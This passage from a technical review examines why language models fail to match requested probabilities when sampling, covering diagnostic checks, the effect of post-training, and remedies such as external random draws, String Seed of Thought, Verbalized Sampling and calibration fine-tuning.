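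When each answer came from a separate call, nearly every model failed to match the requested proportions, even for the coin. Eight of the 11 models had distances from those proportions between 0.27 and 0.32, about what a model would score by always giving the more likely answer.

The researchers' other evidence is that the average Wasserstein distance mostly rises with complexity. However, the same mistake produces a larger distance when the distribution is wider. A model that always answers 0 would be 0.80 from the standard normal distribution, 1.00 from the Laplace and 1.39 from the logistic, all of which are centred on 0. In separate calls, Llama 4 Scout's distances were 0.83, 1.0 and 1.4. Its answers probably clustered near the centre each time, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of complexity.

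Guo, Lv and colleagues measured error with the gap from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which doesn't depend on the width of the distribution. They tested five models on five continuous distributions and ran each test five times, with 200 separate calls each time. A perfect sampler's gap would be below 0.096 in 95% of tests, but the smallest average gap for any model was 0.185.

When asked for a random number between 0 and 1, Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.717 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.30. A model that gave about 0.72 (or 0.28) on every call would get almost the same scores. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B had a gap of 0.268, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee better sampling.

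Written descriptions are harder still because they combine several targets. Zhao and colleagues asked models for 1,000 descriptions of a person wearing a coat, with set proportions for gender, ethnicity, height and colour. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, although seven colours should have been equally common. Llama 4 Scout described women 97% of the time instead of 50.5%. Every model varied height too little, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 5.6 cm instead of 10 cm. Testing one attribute at a time hardly helped, as the models passed only 1 of 20 such tests.

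### Whether calibrated models fail too

No published study appears to have measured both confidence calibration and faithful sampling in the same models, so the best available evidence comes from comparing separate studies of the same model families.

Nakkiran and colleagues found base models that were reliably calibrated on short answers and post-trained models that were not. Both groups included members of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Jang and colleagues tested sampling in three models from those families, each before and after post-training. The table shows two of the three models' total variation distance from five stated targets, with 200 calls per target. The last two rows show what simple rules would score.

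| | Five equal options | 50/50 | 70/30 | 40/10/0/10/40 | 50/20/10/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, base | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, post-trained | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Equal odds for every option | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
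| Always one likeliest option | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The base models did fairly well on the coins and the five equal options, but on the two uneven targets with five options they were about as far off as a model that ignores the percentages and picks at random. The third base model, Qwen2.5-7B, had similar distances on these two targets, 0.30 and 0.36. So models from the well-calibrated group do fail at sampling, but they tend to spread their answers too evenly instead of repeating one.

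Most of the post-trained models' distances were larger. Qwen2.5-7B's distances matched the bottom row exactly, as they would if the model gave the same answer, its most likely one, on every call. The one clear exception was Llama's distance from the 70/30 target, which fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

The comparison is limited because Nakkiran and colleagues' conclusion is about groups of models, and an individual model may be better or worse calibrated than its group. The tasks also differ. A base model is trained to continue text, so it may miss a target proportion because it doesn't treat the request as an instruction. The user would still get the wrong proportions, but this would show little about how the model handles probabilities.

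Calibration results for GPT models conflict. Lovering and colleagues note that Wei and others (2024) reported good calibration, while Phan and others (2025) reported poor calibration. Both could be right, since Wei and others used short factual questions and Phan and others used the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, and overconfidence tends to be worst on hard questions. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, whether a model appears well calibrated can also depend on the source of the confidence scores. The sampling results are consistent, with gpt-4o doing badly in all three studies that tested it.

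Jang and colleagues come closest to testing both calibration and faithful sampling in one model. When gpt-4o was asked to write out the probabilities stated in the prompt, it was 0.03 from the targets on average, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. But the first task doesn't test calibration, because the model only had to repeat numbers from the prompt. A test of both abilities would have to check the same version of a model, at the same settings, on a large set of factual questions and a set of stated proportions.

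## Finding the cause when the proportions are wrong

A model that gives heads too often may have misread the request, may favour a word or a position, or may have token probabilities that are too concentrated. Six checks help separate these causes, and most need only a change to the prompt or the settings.

| Check | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model write out the target? | The fault lies in choosing an answer | The model misread the request or worked out the wrong odds |
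| Can it turn a supplied random number into the right answer? | The fault lies in making the random choice | The model also gets the calculation wrong |
| Does reordering the options change their shares? | The model favours a position | It favours a word or the likelier answer |
| Does a higher temperature bring the shares close to the target? | The token probabilities are too concentrated | They favour the wrong answers, or the gaps are too wide |
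| Is the base model closer to the target? | Post-training probably made the error worse | The error was there before post-training |
| Do the totals improve when the prompt includes earlier answers? | The model can balance a running count | It fails to use the count |

Most of these checks appear in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, where Gu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models.

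### The size of the failure

The three targets were a digit from 0 to 9 with equal odds, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a number drawn from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro each answered 1,024 separate calls per target. A perfect sampler gets a p-value above 0.05 in 95% of such tests. All 12 of the models' p-values were below $10^{-41}$.

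These p-values are so small partly because of the large number of calls, so it helps to convert them to Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances. For the normal distribution, the distances are roughly 0.2 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 0.35 for the two Qwen3 models and just under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A perfect sampler would stay below about 0.04 in 95% of tests, and a model that always answered 0 would score 0.5.

Such errors can cause problems in practical tasks. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options, the models usually put the right answer at C.

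In the other test, the model was a security agent that had to pick one of four servers to inspect. The prompt told it to give every server the same probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. An attacker who has watched the agent for long enough will choose the server it inspects least, so the attack succeeds with probability

$$1 - \min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)$$

where each $p$ is the share of inspections a server receives. The smallest of four shares can't be more than a quarter, so the best the agent can do is hold the attacker to 75%. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3 Flash allowed 96.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each allowed 99.9%. A perfect sampler would score about 77% in a test of this length, because chance makes the shares slightly uneven.

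Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C on 70.0% of calls, B on 29.7%, A on 0.2% and D on 0.1%. An agent that always inspected the same server would allow 100% of attacks on the others. Varying between B and C gave almost no protection, because the model almost never inspected A or D.

### Stating the target

The easiest check is to ask the model, in a separate call, to write out the probability of each answer. If the probabilities are wrong, the model misread the request or miscalculated the odds. GPT-4o passes this check. It wrote out stated targets almost perfectly but missed them badly when it gave one answer per call.

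Reasoning text can also show whether a model has understood the target. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning gave each digit a probability of 1/10 and mentioned an "internal pseudo-random number generator", which the model does not have. The reasoning ended with 3, but the model replied 8. The published text was a summary of the reasoning, which may explain the mismatch.

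If a model can already state the target, explaining it again is unlikely to help. Jang and colleagues tried six changes to gpt-4o's prompt. One added the shares the model had produced in earlier tests, and another added 20 examples in the right proportions. The average total variation distance was between 0.43 and 0.52 with these changes, compared with 0.52 without them. On 100 survey questions, the model's error in describing opinions was almost uncorrelated with its error in sampling them.

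The check should have the model give probabilities, because a model can name a distribution correctly without being able to calculate its values. Arabi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on six types of distribution, such as the binomial and the Poisson. For five of them, it named the type and its parameters correctly for at least 90% of targets. But when they prompted it to list possible answers with their probabilities, using a set of types that included some new ones, the lists had a median distance of 0.71 from the target. A model this small may get the proportions wrong partly because it miscalculates the probabilities.

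### Supplying the random number

To choose at random, a model needs something that varies between calls and the ability to turn that variation into answers in the right proportions. Gu and colleagues tested this ability on its own by putting a new random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt.

In one call, the supplied number was 0.337 and the target was left 20%, right 40%, up 30% and down 10%. Qwen3-32B gave each direction a section of the range from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability: 0 to 0.2 for left, 0.2 to 0.6 for right, 0.6 to 0.9 for up and 0.9 to 1 for down. Since 0.337 falls in the section for right, the model answered "right". The supplied numbers are spread evenly, so a model that applies this rule correctly will match the target proportions, apart from random variation.

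The table shows p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

| Parameters (billions) | Digits 0 to 9 | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | below $10^{-200}$ |
| 1.7 | 0.0002 | below $10^{-185}$ |
| 4 | 0.23 | below $10^{-45}$ |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four larger models have the same p-value for digits, as they would if they all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. The normal distribution requires a harder formula, and only the models with at least 8 billion parameters passed.

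Gu and colleagues also gave models the code for a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into numbers that look random. The models had to work through the formula without running the code. Given a seed, Qwen3-8B calculated the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. When the models had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and their answers became biased again.

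A model can also fail this check because the arithmetic is too hard. The generator needs two rounds to produce a normal number, and the second multiplies two very large numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the right result less than 5% of the time. A coin or a short list of options therefore works better for the check.

Jang and colleagues found the same weak point in gpt-4o's reasoning. For a choice between A at 70% and B at 30%, they told the model to draw a number between 0 and 1 in its reasoning and answer A if the number was below 0.7. In 200 replies, the numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65. If they had been evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 60 would have been above 0.7. The model applied the rule correctly every time, so it always answered A. On one target with five uneven options, though, the model also misapplied the rule, and only 20% of its answers matched the number it had written.

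Gu and colleagues conclude that the models fail at generating random numbers. In Jang and colleagues' account, the software supplies the randomness when it draws each token, so the model only has to give the tokens the right probabilities, which it fails to do. Both descriptions fit the results, because a model that is given a random number can calculate its answer and no longer has to spread its probability over several answers.

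Token probabilities support the second description for models that answer immediately. Arabi and colleagues calculated the exact probability of every answer for 27 targets with at most 12 possible answers. The small Qwen model's median distance from the target was 0.37, so its probabilities were already wrong before the software drew a token.

### Reordering the options

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C most often, but C was also third on the list, so the model could have been favouring either the letter or the position. Listing the servers as D, C, B, A would show which. If the model still chose C, it would be favouring the letter, and if it switched to B, it would be favouring the third position. Gu and colleagues found a preference for position by rearranging the list of directions.

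If the model still chooses the option with the higher probability after the probabilities are swapped, as models that switch abruptly at 50% do, a preference for a word or position can't be the main cause of the wrong proportions.

Small layout changes are a useful comparison when testing the effect of other changes to a prompt. On survey questions, Jang and colleagues changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and where the prompt described the respondent. This increased the average entropy of repeated answers by 0.417 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Changing spaces, punctuation and the opening words increased it by only 0.003 nats. They could not explain why order and wording had such a large effect.

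### Changing the temperature and the reasoning

Because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, it can help a model that favours the right answer too strongly, but it can't make the model favour a different one.

Gu and colleagues varied the temperature of Qwen3 models from 0 to 2, keeping the other settings at their recommended values. They also varied top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 tokens to no limit. For evenly distributed targets, the p-values stayed close to zero throughout, and the models kept favouring the same answers. The highest p-value for a normal distribution was $7 \times 10^{-8}$, at a temperature of 1.8.

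This is correctly counted as a failure, but it hides an improvement. If that test also used 1,024 answers, the p-value corresponds to a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of about 0.09, well below the gap of about 0.35 for Qwen3 models at the recommended settings. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the models still failed, and they also gave more invalid replies and extremely large numbers.

Even choosing the best temperature for each target may not help much. Arabi and colleagues did this for 100 targets using the correct probabilities, which a user could not normally do. The median distance, after subtracting what a perfect sampler would score by chance, fell only from 0.589 to 0.478.

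Token probabilities can also show whether asking for a target proportion concentrates the probability even more on one answer. Before Jang and colleagues added the 70/30 target to their prompt, gpt-4o's logit for A was 6.5 higher than its logit for B, which means odds of about 665 to 1. Adding the target increased the gap to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1.

Turning off reasoning can make the proportions better or worse. Qwen3-8B gave several numbers from 1 to 100 when it reasoned, but always gave 42 when it answered immediately. Foster found the opposite for Qwen3.8 27B, whose error doubled with reasoning. The target probabilities may explain the difference. When all numbers are equally likely, reasoning can take a different path on each call and lead to different numbers. When one option is more likely than the others, reasoning can turn into an argument for choosing it. Both kinds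 of target are therefore worth testing with reasoning on and off.

### Comparing with the base model

To compare post-trained models with their base versions, Gu and colleagues asked each model for a random digit with reasoning turned off and read the probabilities for the first token. They rescaled the ten digits' probabilities to sum to 100%.

| Model | Most likely digit | Least likely digit | Total variation distance from equal odds |
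|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 5.0% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66.2% | below 0.01% | 0.77 |
| OLMo3-7B, base | 13.6% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| OLMo3-7B, post-trained | 69.4% | 0.02% | 0.65 |

The post-trained models put about two thirds of their probability on one digit. The base models were much closer to equal odds, but so is any model that spreads its probability widely regardless of the request. The check therefore also needs an uneven target, such as the five-option targets on which base models did poorly.

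To make the comparison fairer, Jang and colleagues put three worked examples in the base models' prompts to make the task clear. They also compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Its average distance over five targets rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. It then rose to 0.411 after training on preferences between pairs of replies, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

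Additional training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions more tokens than its base model, but without instruction training, and its average distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model had a distance of 0.540.

In another experiment they varied the amount of post-training directly. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They took the difference between the weights before and after post-training, multiplied it by a factor $\alpha$, and added it to the base model:

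$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the post-trained model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ makes the change from base to post-trained a quarter larger than the developers made it. All versions received the same prompt. The table shows the average distance from the five targets.

| $\alpha$ | OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5, all post-training |
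|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

This is good evidence that post-training increased the error in these models, since nothing else differed between the versions. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The OLMo-2 stages also build on one another, so comparing them doesn't show what each stage would do alone. Users of models such as Gemini and Claude can't run this check unless the developer gives them access to the base model.

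### Why post-training could have this effect

Rewarding each answer on its own is one possible cause, because a model then gets the most reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a user asks for heads 30% of the time, and the reward happens to be 1 for "heads" and 0.9 for "tails". A model that follows the request averages $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.93$, while one that always answers "heads" averages 1.

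How much the usual penalty for moving away from the base model helps depends on its weight, $\beta$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model's probabilities $b_i$, and answer $a_i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, the best shares $q_i$ are

$$q_i \propto b_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

A larger penalty weight $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its base version. If the base model has the right proportions for this coin, a $\beta$ of 1 leads to 32% heads, 0.1 to 54%, and 0.02 to 98%. Arabi and colleagues used 0.02 in their training runs. The penalty limits how far the answers concentrate, but a small difference in reward can still push the model far from the target.

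If both answers earn the same reward, this objective keeps the base model's proportions, even if they are wrong. This would happen if the reward checked only whether each answer was valid.

One of gpt-4o's mistakes fits this explanation well. Jang and colleagues asked it to answer 1 or 5 with equal probability, and never 2, 3 or 4. It answered 1 on all 200 calls. Each reply could meet the ban on 2, 3 and 4 by itself, and all of them did, but an even split can only appear across multiple replies.

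Jang and colleagues also suggest that single-answer rewards favour repetition, but they did not test this by changing the rewards. Their other results show that rewards can't be the only cause. OLMo-2's error had already increased after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards. Mistral-7B-v0.3's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developer says it was post-trained with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning from human feedback. Perhaps the fine-tuning examples rarely give different replies to the same request, so the model learns to give one answer. Raters' preference for typical text could have the same effect.

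### Including earlier answers

The last check is to put the model's previous answers in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier digits, it chose each digit nearly equally often. But it tended to avoid the digits it had just given, so its answers were not independent. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the list was irrelevant, although its answers as a whole depended on it. With only the latest digit in the prompt, the model mostly switched between 7 and either 1 or 2.

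Better totals therefore show that the model can balance a count, but not that it can sample. If the security agent avoided servers it had just inspected, an attacker could wait for an inspection and then attack that server. This check also has a limited range, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed on the normal distribution and Qwen3-32B had difficulty even with digits.

The same thing happens when a model writes several answers in one reply. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for lists of different lengths from five equally likely options. The average distance was 0.60 for lists of one answer, 0.24 for two and close to 0 for five. They then compared ten lists of 20 answers, each from a separate call, for each of five targets. The order was nearly identical across lists, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. The model was building a list with the right totals instead of making 20 random choices.

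*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by how they construct such lists. The researchers asked eight models for long lists of numbers and read the token probabilities at each position. In D-models (deterministic), one number had nearly all the probability at each position, usually more than 90% on average. This group included Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In E-models (exploratory), the probabilities at each position were closer to the target. Mistral Small, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were in this group.

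The totals do not show the difference. The table converts the reported averages to total variation distance and adds the score a perfect sampler would get with 100 numbers.

| Target | D-models | E-models | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on one number, 10% on each of three others | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 20% on one number, 10% on each of eight others | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The D-models' totals were as close to the flatter target as a perfect sampler's, even though the models gave almost all the probability to a single number each time they wrote one. Raising the temperature affected D-models less than E-models, as expected when the probabilities start out more concentrated.

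Gu, Shen and colleagues tested whether D-models correct their totals as they go, by raising the probability of numbers that have appeared too rarely so far. The correlation between a number's shortfall and the next change in its probability was below 0.1. They suggest that the models follow a plan for the whole list, but they did not test this directly. Their measure could also miss a correction spread over several steps.

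The two labels may describe a model's behaviour on one task better than the model itself. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average probability of the top answer was 0.895 for D-models and 0.887 for E-models. Llama 3.1, a D-model, had the lowest average, 0.734. GPT-4o counts as an E-model because it spreads its probabilities when it writes a long list. But across separate calls, it gave the same answer at least 98% of the time on every uneven target Jang and colleagues tried.

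## Correcting the proportions

Developers can correct a model's proportions by drawing a random number outside the model, changing the prompt, or training the model further. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External random number | Ordinary software draws the answer | A full list of answers and their probabilities | A few lines of code |
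| String Seed of Thought | The model writes a random string and computes its answer from it | A model that can do the arithmetic | A longer reply on every call |
| Verbalized Sampling | The model lists several answers with probabilities | A rule for picking from the list | A longer reply on every call |
| Calibration Fine-Tuning | The model trains on answers in known proportions | Access to the model's weights | Worse results on some other tasks, mainly arithmetic |

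### Drawing the number outside the model

For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and return "heads" if it is below 0.3. The proportions are exact, apart from chance variation. Baldelli and colleagues, who developed one of the training methods, still recommend this approach when someone has written down the distribution and needs exact draws. The model can write the text around the result, for example by describing a coin that has just landed heads.

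Software can also take over one part of a larger task. When a model writes a quiz question, a program can shuffle the four options afterwards and update the answer key. The right answer then appears in each position a quarter of the time, even if the model always put it at C.

If the answers can be listed but the prompt doesn't give their probabilities, the model can write the probabilities in one call and software can draw from them. This uses the model's stronger skill, since gpt-4o was far better at writing out stated targets than at sampling from them. But any error in the written probabilities carries over to the draws. GPT-4's survey percentages had a total variation distance of 0.229 from real opinions, and perfect draws from those percentages would be just as far off.

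The approach fails when nobody can list the answers, as with a short story or a random city anywhere in the world. A developer can still put a random string in the prompt and let the model use it. Misaki and Akiba tried this with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests. They counted how many of eight replies to each request were meaningfully different.

On NoveltyBench, the average number of distinct answers was 4.70 when the prompt simply asked for variety and 6.00 when each prompt included a new random string. It was 5.72 when the model could call a random number tool, partly because the model often got the tool's name or inputs wrong. String Seed of Thought, the paper's own method, reached 6.19, only slightly more than the supplied string. NoveltyBench measures variety and has no target proportions, so it can't test whether any of these methods samples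 faithfully.

### String Seed of Thought

String Seed of Thought produces randomness within the reply by prompting the model to write a complex random string, use all of it to work out an answer, and show the calculation.

Computers store each character as a number. Suppose the target is 30% heads and 70% tails, and the model writes "aK3". The character codes are 97, 75 and 51, which sum to 223. If a last digit of 0 to 2 means heads and 3 to 9 means tails, the answer is tails. A different string on the next call may give heads.

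Misaki and Akiba expect a model to be less biased when it writes a string than when it chooses between heads and tails. Adding up the codes then reduces the remaining bias. Suppose a fair coin flip is decided by whether the sum is odd or even, and each code is odd 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sum is odd 70% of the time with one character, 42% with two, and 53.2% with three. With ten characters, the probability is within 0.01 percentage points of 50%.

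Misaki and Akiba prove a general limit on this error. Let $M$ be the number of possible remainders, such as 2 for odd or even and 10 for the last digit. Let $\eta_i$ be the distribution of the remainder for the $i$-th character, and $U$ the distribution in which all remainders are equally likely. If the $n$ characters are independent, the remainder of their sum satisfies

$$d_{TV}(\text{sum}, U) \le \frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2} \prod_{i=1}^{n} 2\,d_{TV}(\eta_i, U)$$

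The full theorem adds a term for chance variation over a finite number of calls. For the odd-or-even coin, the limit is $0.5 \times 0.4^n$, which is exactly the error in the example. The main theorem assumes that $M$ is prime, which 10 is not, but a more general version in the appendix leads to the same limit for the last digit. If every character is at a distance $\delta$ from equal odds, the limit is $1.5 \times (2\delta)^n$:

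| Characters in the string | Limit if $\delta = 0.25$ | Limit if $\delta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.00002 | 0.04 |
| 32 | below 0.000000001 | 0.001 |

A string as short as "aK3" therefore guarantees little, while a string of 32 characters is enough even if each character is quite predictable. If $\delta$ is 0.5 or more, the limit does not shrink as the string gets longer. For example, if a model used only characters with even codes, the sum would be even no matter how long the string was.

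The same limit applies to uneven targets, because grouping digits into heads and tails can't increase the total variation distance. Some targets need more than one digit. For example, the ten values of the last digit can't be divided into three equal groups, but the 100 values of the last two digits can be divided almost equally, into groups of 33, 33 and 34.

The theorem assumes that characters are independent, but a language model generates each part of a string based on the earlier parts. Misaki and Akiba checked 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1, with an average length of 45 characters. The codes of neighbouring characters were close to independent, with a distance from independence of 0.016 for odd and even codes. They also proved a second theorem that allows dependence between characters. It replaces the sum with a formula chosen at random from a suitable family, and the error again shrinks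 quickly as the string gets longer.

Both theorems assume that the model makes no arithmetic mistakes. When Misaki and Akiba varied the string length for DeepSeek-R1 on a target with nine options, the distance fell from 0.45 at 8 characters to 0.14 at 24, close to a random number generator's 0.13. It then rose to 0.26 at 128 characters, which they attribute to mistakes in longer calculations.

### Results with a random string

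Misaki and Akiba compared five models with a random number generator, using ten sets of 100 calls per target. The table shows average total variation distances. In the nine-option target, one option has a probability of 36% and each of the others has 8%.

| | 30/70, ordinary prompt | 30/70, with string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
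| gpt-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random number generator | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

Their main score is Jensen-Shannon divergence multiplied by 1,000. On the 30/70 target, gpt-4o scored 117.28 with the ordinary prompt, which is the score for always answering tails. The score was the same in all ten sets, so gpt-4o must have answered tails on all 1,000 calls. With the random string it scored 9.59, compared with 1.93 for the random number generator.

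QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, came closest to the generator. In a separate test, Misaki and Akiba had another model reason for longer before giving a random whole number from 0 to 127, and its numbers became more evenly spread.

The method fails when a model uses only part of its string. QwQ-32B started 947 of 1,000 strings with "7". In 50 replies it used only the first character, and the 45 of those strings that began with "7" produced 43 tails and 2 heads. This explains a bias of only about two percentage points for the fair coin, but the bias would be much larger if the model used only the first character more often. Telling the model to use the whole string should help.

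The gains are much smaller for continuous numbers. With the string, DeepSeek-R1's average Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap fell from 0.220 to 0.187 for numbers between 0 and 1, and from 0.129 to 0.108 for the normal distribution. A perfect sampler drawing 100 numbers would average about 0.09.

Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors, against ten programs designed to exploit patterns in an opponent's moves. Each match had 100 rounds, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The programs could use the full history of both players' moves, but the model couldn't. With the random string, the model's average score was close to zero, as expected from a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. It scored lower when it was told to follow a Nash equilibrium with no mention of a string, and it consistently lost when it was told only to play well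 and vary its moves.

Small models often can't carry out the method. With a random string, Qwen3-1.7B's Jensen-Shannon score for a fair coin worsened from 20.82 to 106.70, roughly the change from a 70/30 split to a 90/10 split. Qwen3-4B also got worse on a fair coin and on three equal options, although both models improved on the 30/70 coin. A version of Qwen3-4B with more reasoning training improved on all five targets, so size alone doesn't determine whether the method works.

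Baldelli and colleagues had less success with the method when they asked 12 models for numbers from named mathematical distributions. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B improved, but on new types of distribution, only about 60% of Qwen3-14B's replies and about 8% of Qwen3-8B's contained a valid number. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may have cut off some calculations.

### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling changes the request. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of a single joke. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that introduced the method, also suggests that post-trained models repeat themselves because people who rate replies prefer typical text and training strengthens that preference.

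To test the explanation, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated strength of this preference, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no preference.

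The earlier formula for training with a penalty of weight $\beta$ shows what such a preference would do. Let $b_i$ be the base model's probability for answer $a_i$ and $r_i$ the answer's true quality. If raters in effect add $\alpha \ln b_i$ to the reward, the best shares become

$$q_i \propto b_i^{\gamma}\, e^{r_i/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When all the answers are equally good, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$. Suppose a base model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time. With $\gamma = 5$, the trained model tells it 88% of the time. The ratings show that the preference exists, but not how large its effect is in a particular model. The estimates of $\alpha$ use likelihood per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

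The explanation also can't account for all of the problem. OLMo-2's proportions got worse after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on raters' preferences. If a base model assigns 50% to each of two equally good answers, raising both probabilities to the same power and renormalizing leaves them at 50%.

The proposed reason for asking for a list is that the most likely reply depends on the request. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, while for several jokes with probabilities it is a varied list, which should resemble the range of jokes in the base model's training text.

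In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly, and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. Users can get more unusual answers by asking for ones with probabilities below some threshold. Very long lists reduced quality, so the researchers asked for a few answers per call.

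These results support using the method to get variety, but a varied list can still have the wrong proportions. For the prompt "Name a US state", one list gave California a probability of 0.25 and Alaska 0.17. If every state should be equally likely, each needs a probability of 0.02. The written probabilities may instead reflect how often people mention each state.

The user also needs a way to choose one answer from the list. Always taking the first item could return California every time. Software can instead use an external random number to draw from the list according to the probabilities the model wrote. The method would add nothing for a 30/70 coin, because the user already has the options and their probabilities. It is more useful for jokes or stories, where the model has to supply the options.

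### Calibration Fine-Tuning

Baldelli and colleagues trained models to sample directly. Every training prompt was simply a request for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. They compared two training objectives.

The **soft-target** objective trains the model to match the correct probabilities at each step. For a 30/70 coin, these are 0.3 for "heads" and 0.7 for "tails". For longer answers, the program lists the possible numbers and calculates the correct probability of each next token, as in the earlier example of whole numbers from 1 to 20. Training then reduces the KL divergence between those probabilities and the model's.

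The **hard-target** objective uses ordinary examples. A random number generator draws an answer from the target, and the model trains to predict it. For the coin, about 30% of the examples would say "heads" and 70% "tails". If the model gives heads a probability of $q$, its average log loss is

$$-0.3 \ln q - 0.7 \ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.3$. The model therefore learns the proportions although no single example contains them. It needs to see each prompt many times, so Baldelli and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt in each of two passes through the data.

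The study tested 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. It covered 36 families of distributions, 24 for training and 12 used only for testing. Training left the original weights unchanged and added a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Training on four graphics processors took a median of 1.8 minutes per model with soft targets and 18.3 minutes with hard targets.

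The main score was Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the middle 90% of the target distribution. Both objectives reduced it by a median factor of two to four, including on distributions not used in training. The table shows this score on the new families for four of the models, along with the percentage of 100 primary-school arithmetic problems each solved.

| | Sampling error: before / soft / hard | Arithmetic: before / soft / hard |
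|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 / 0.177 / 0.166 | 69 / 48 / 68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 / 0.097 / 0.116 | 86 / 90 / 88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.247 / 0.135 / 0.156 | 90 / 89 / 86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 / 0.149 / 0.112 | 62 / 2 / 3 |

The sampling errors are much smaller after training but still far larger than a perfect sampler's. With the 1,000 calls per prompt used here, a perfect sampler would score about 0.01 on a fair coin or a normal distribution.

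Changing the temperature still left 10 of the 12 untrained models with larger errors than both of their trained versions. This was true even though Baldelli and colleagues chose the best of seven temperatures for each prompt after seeing the scores, which a user can't do. At a temperature of 3, no model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time.

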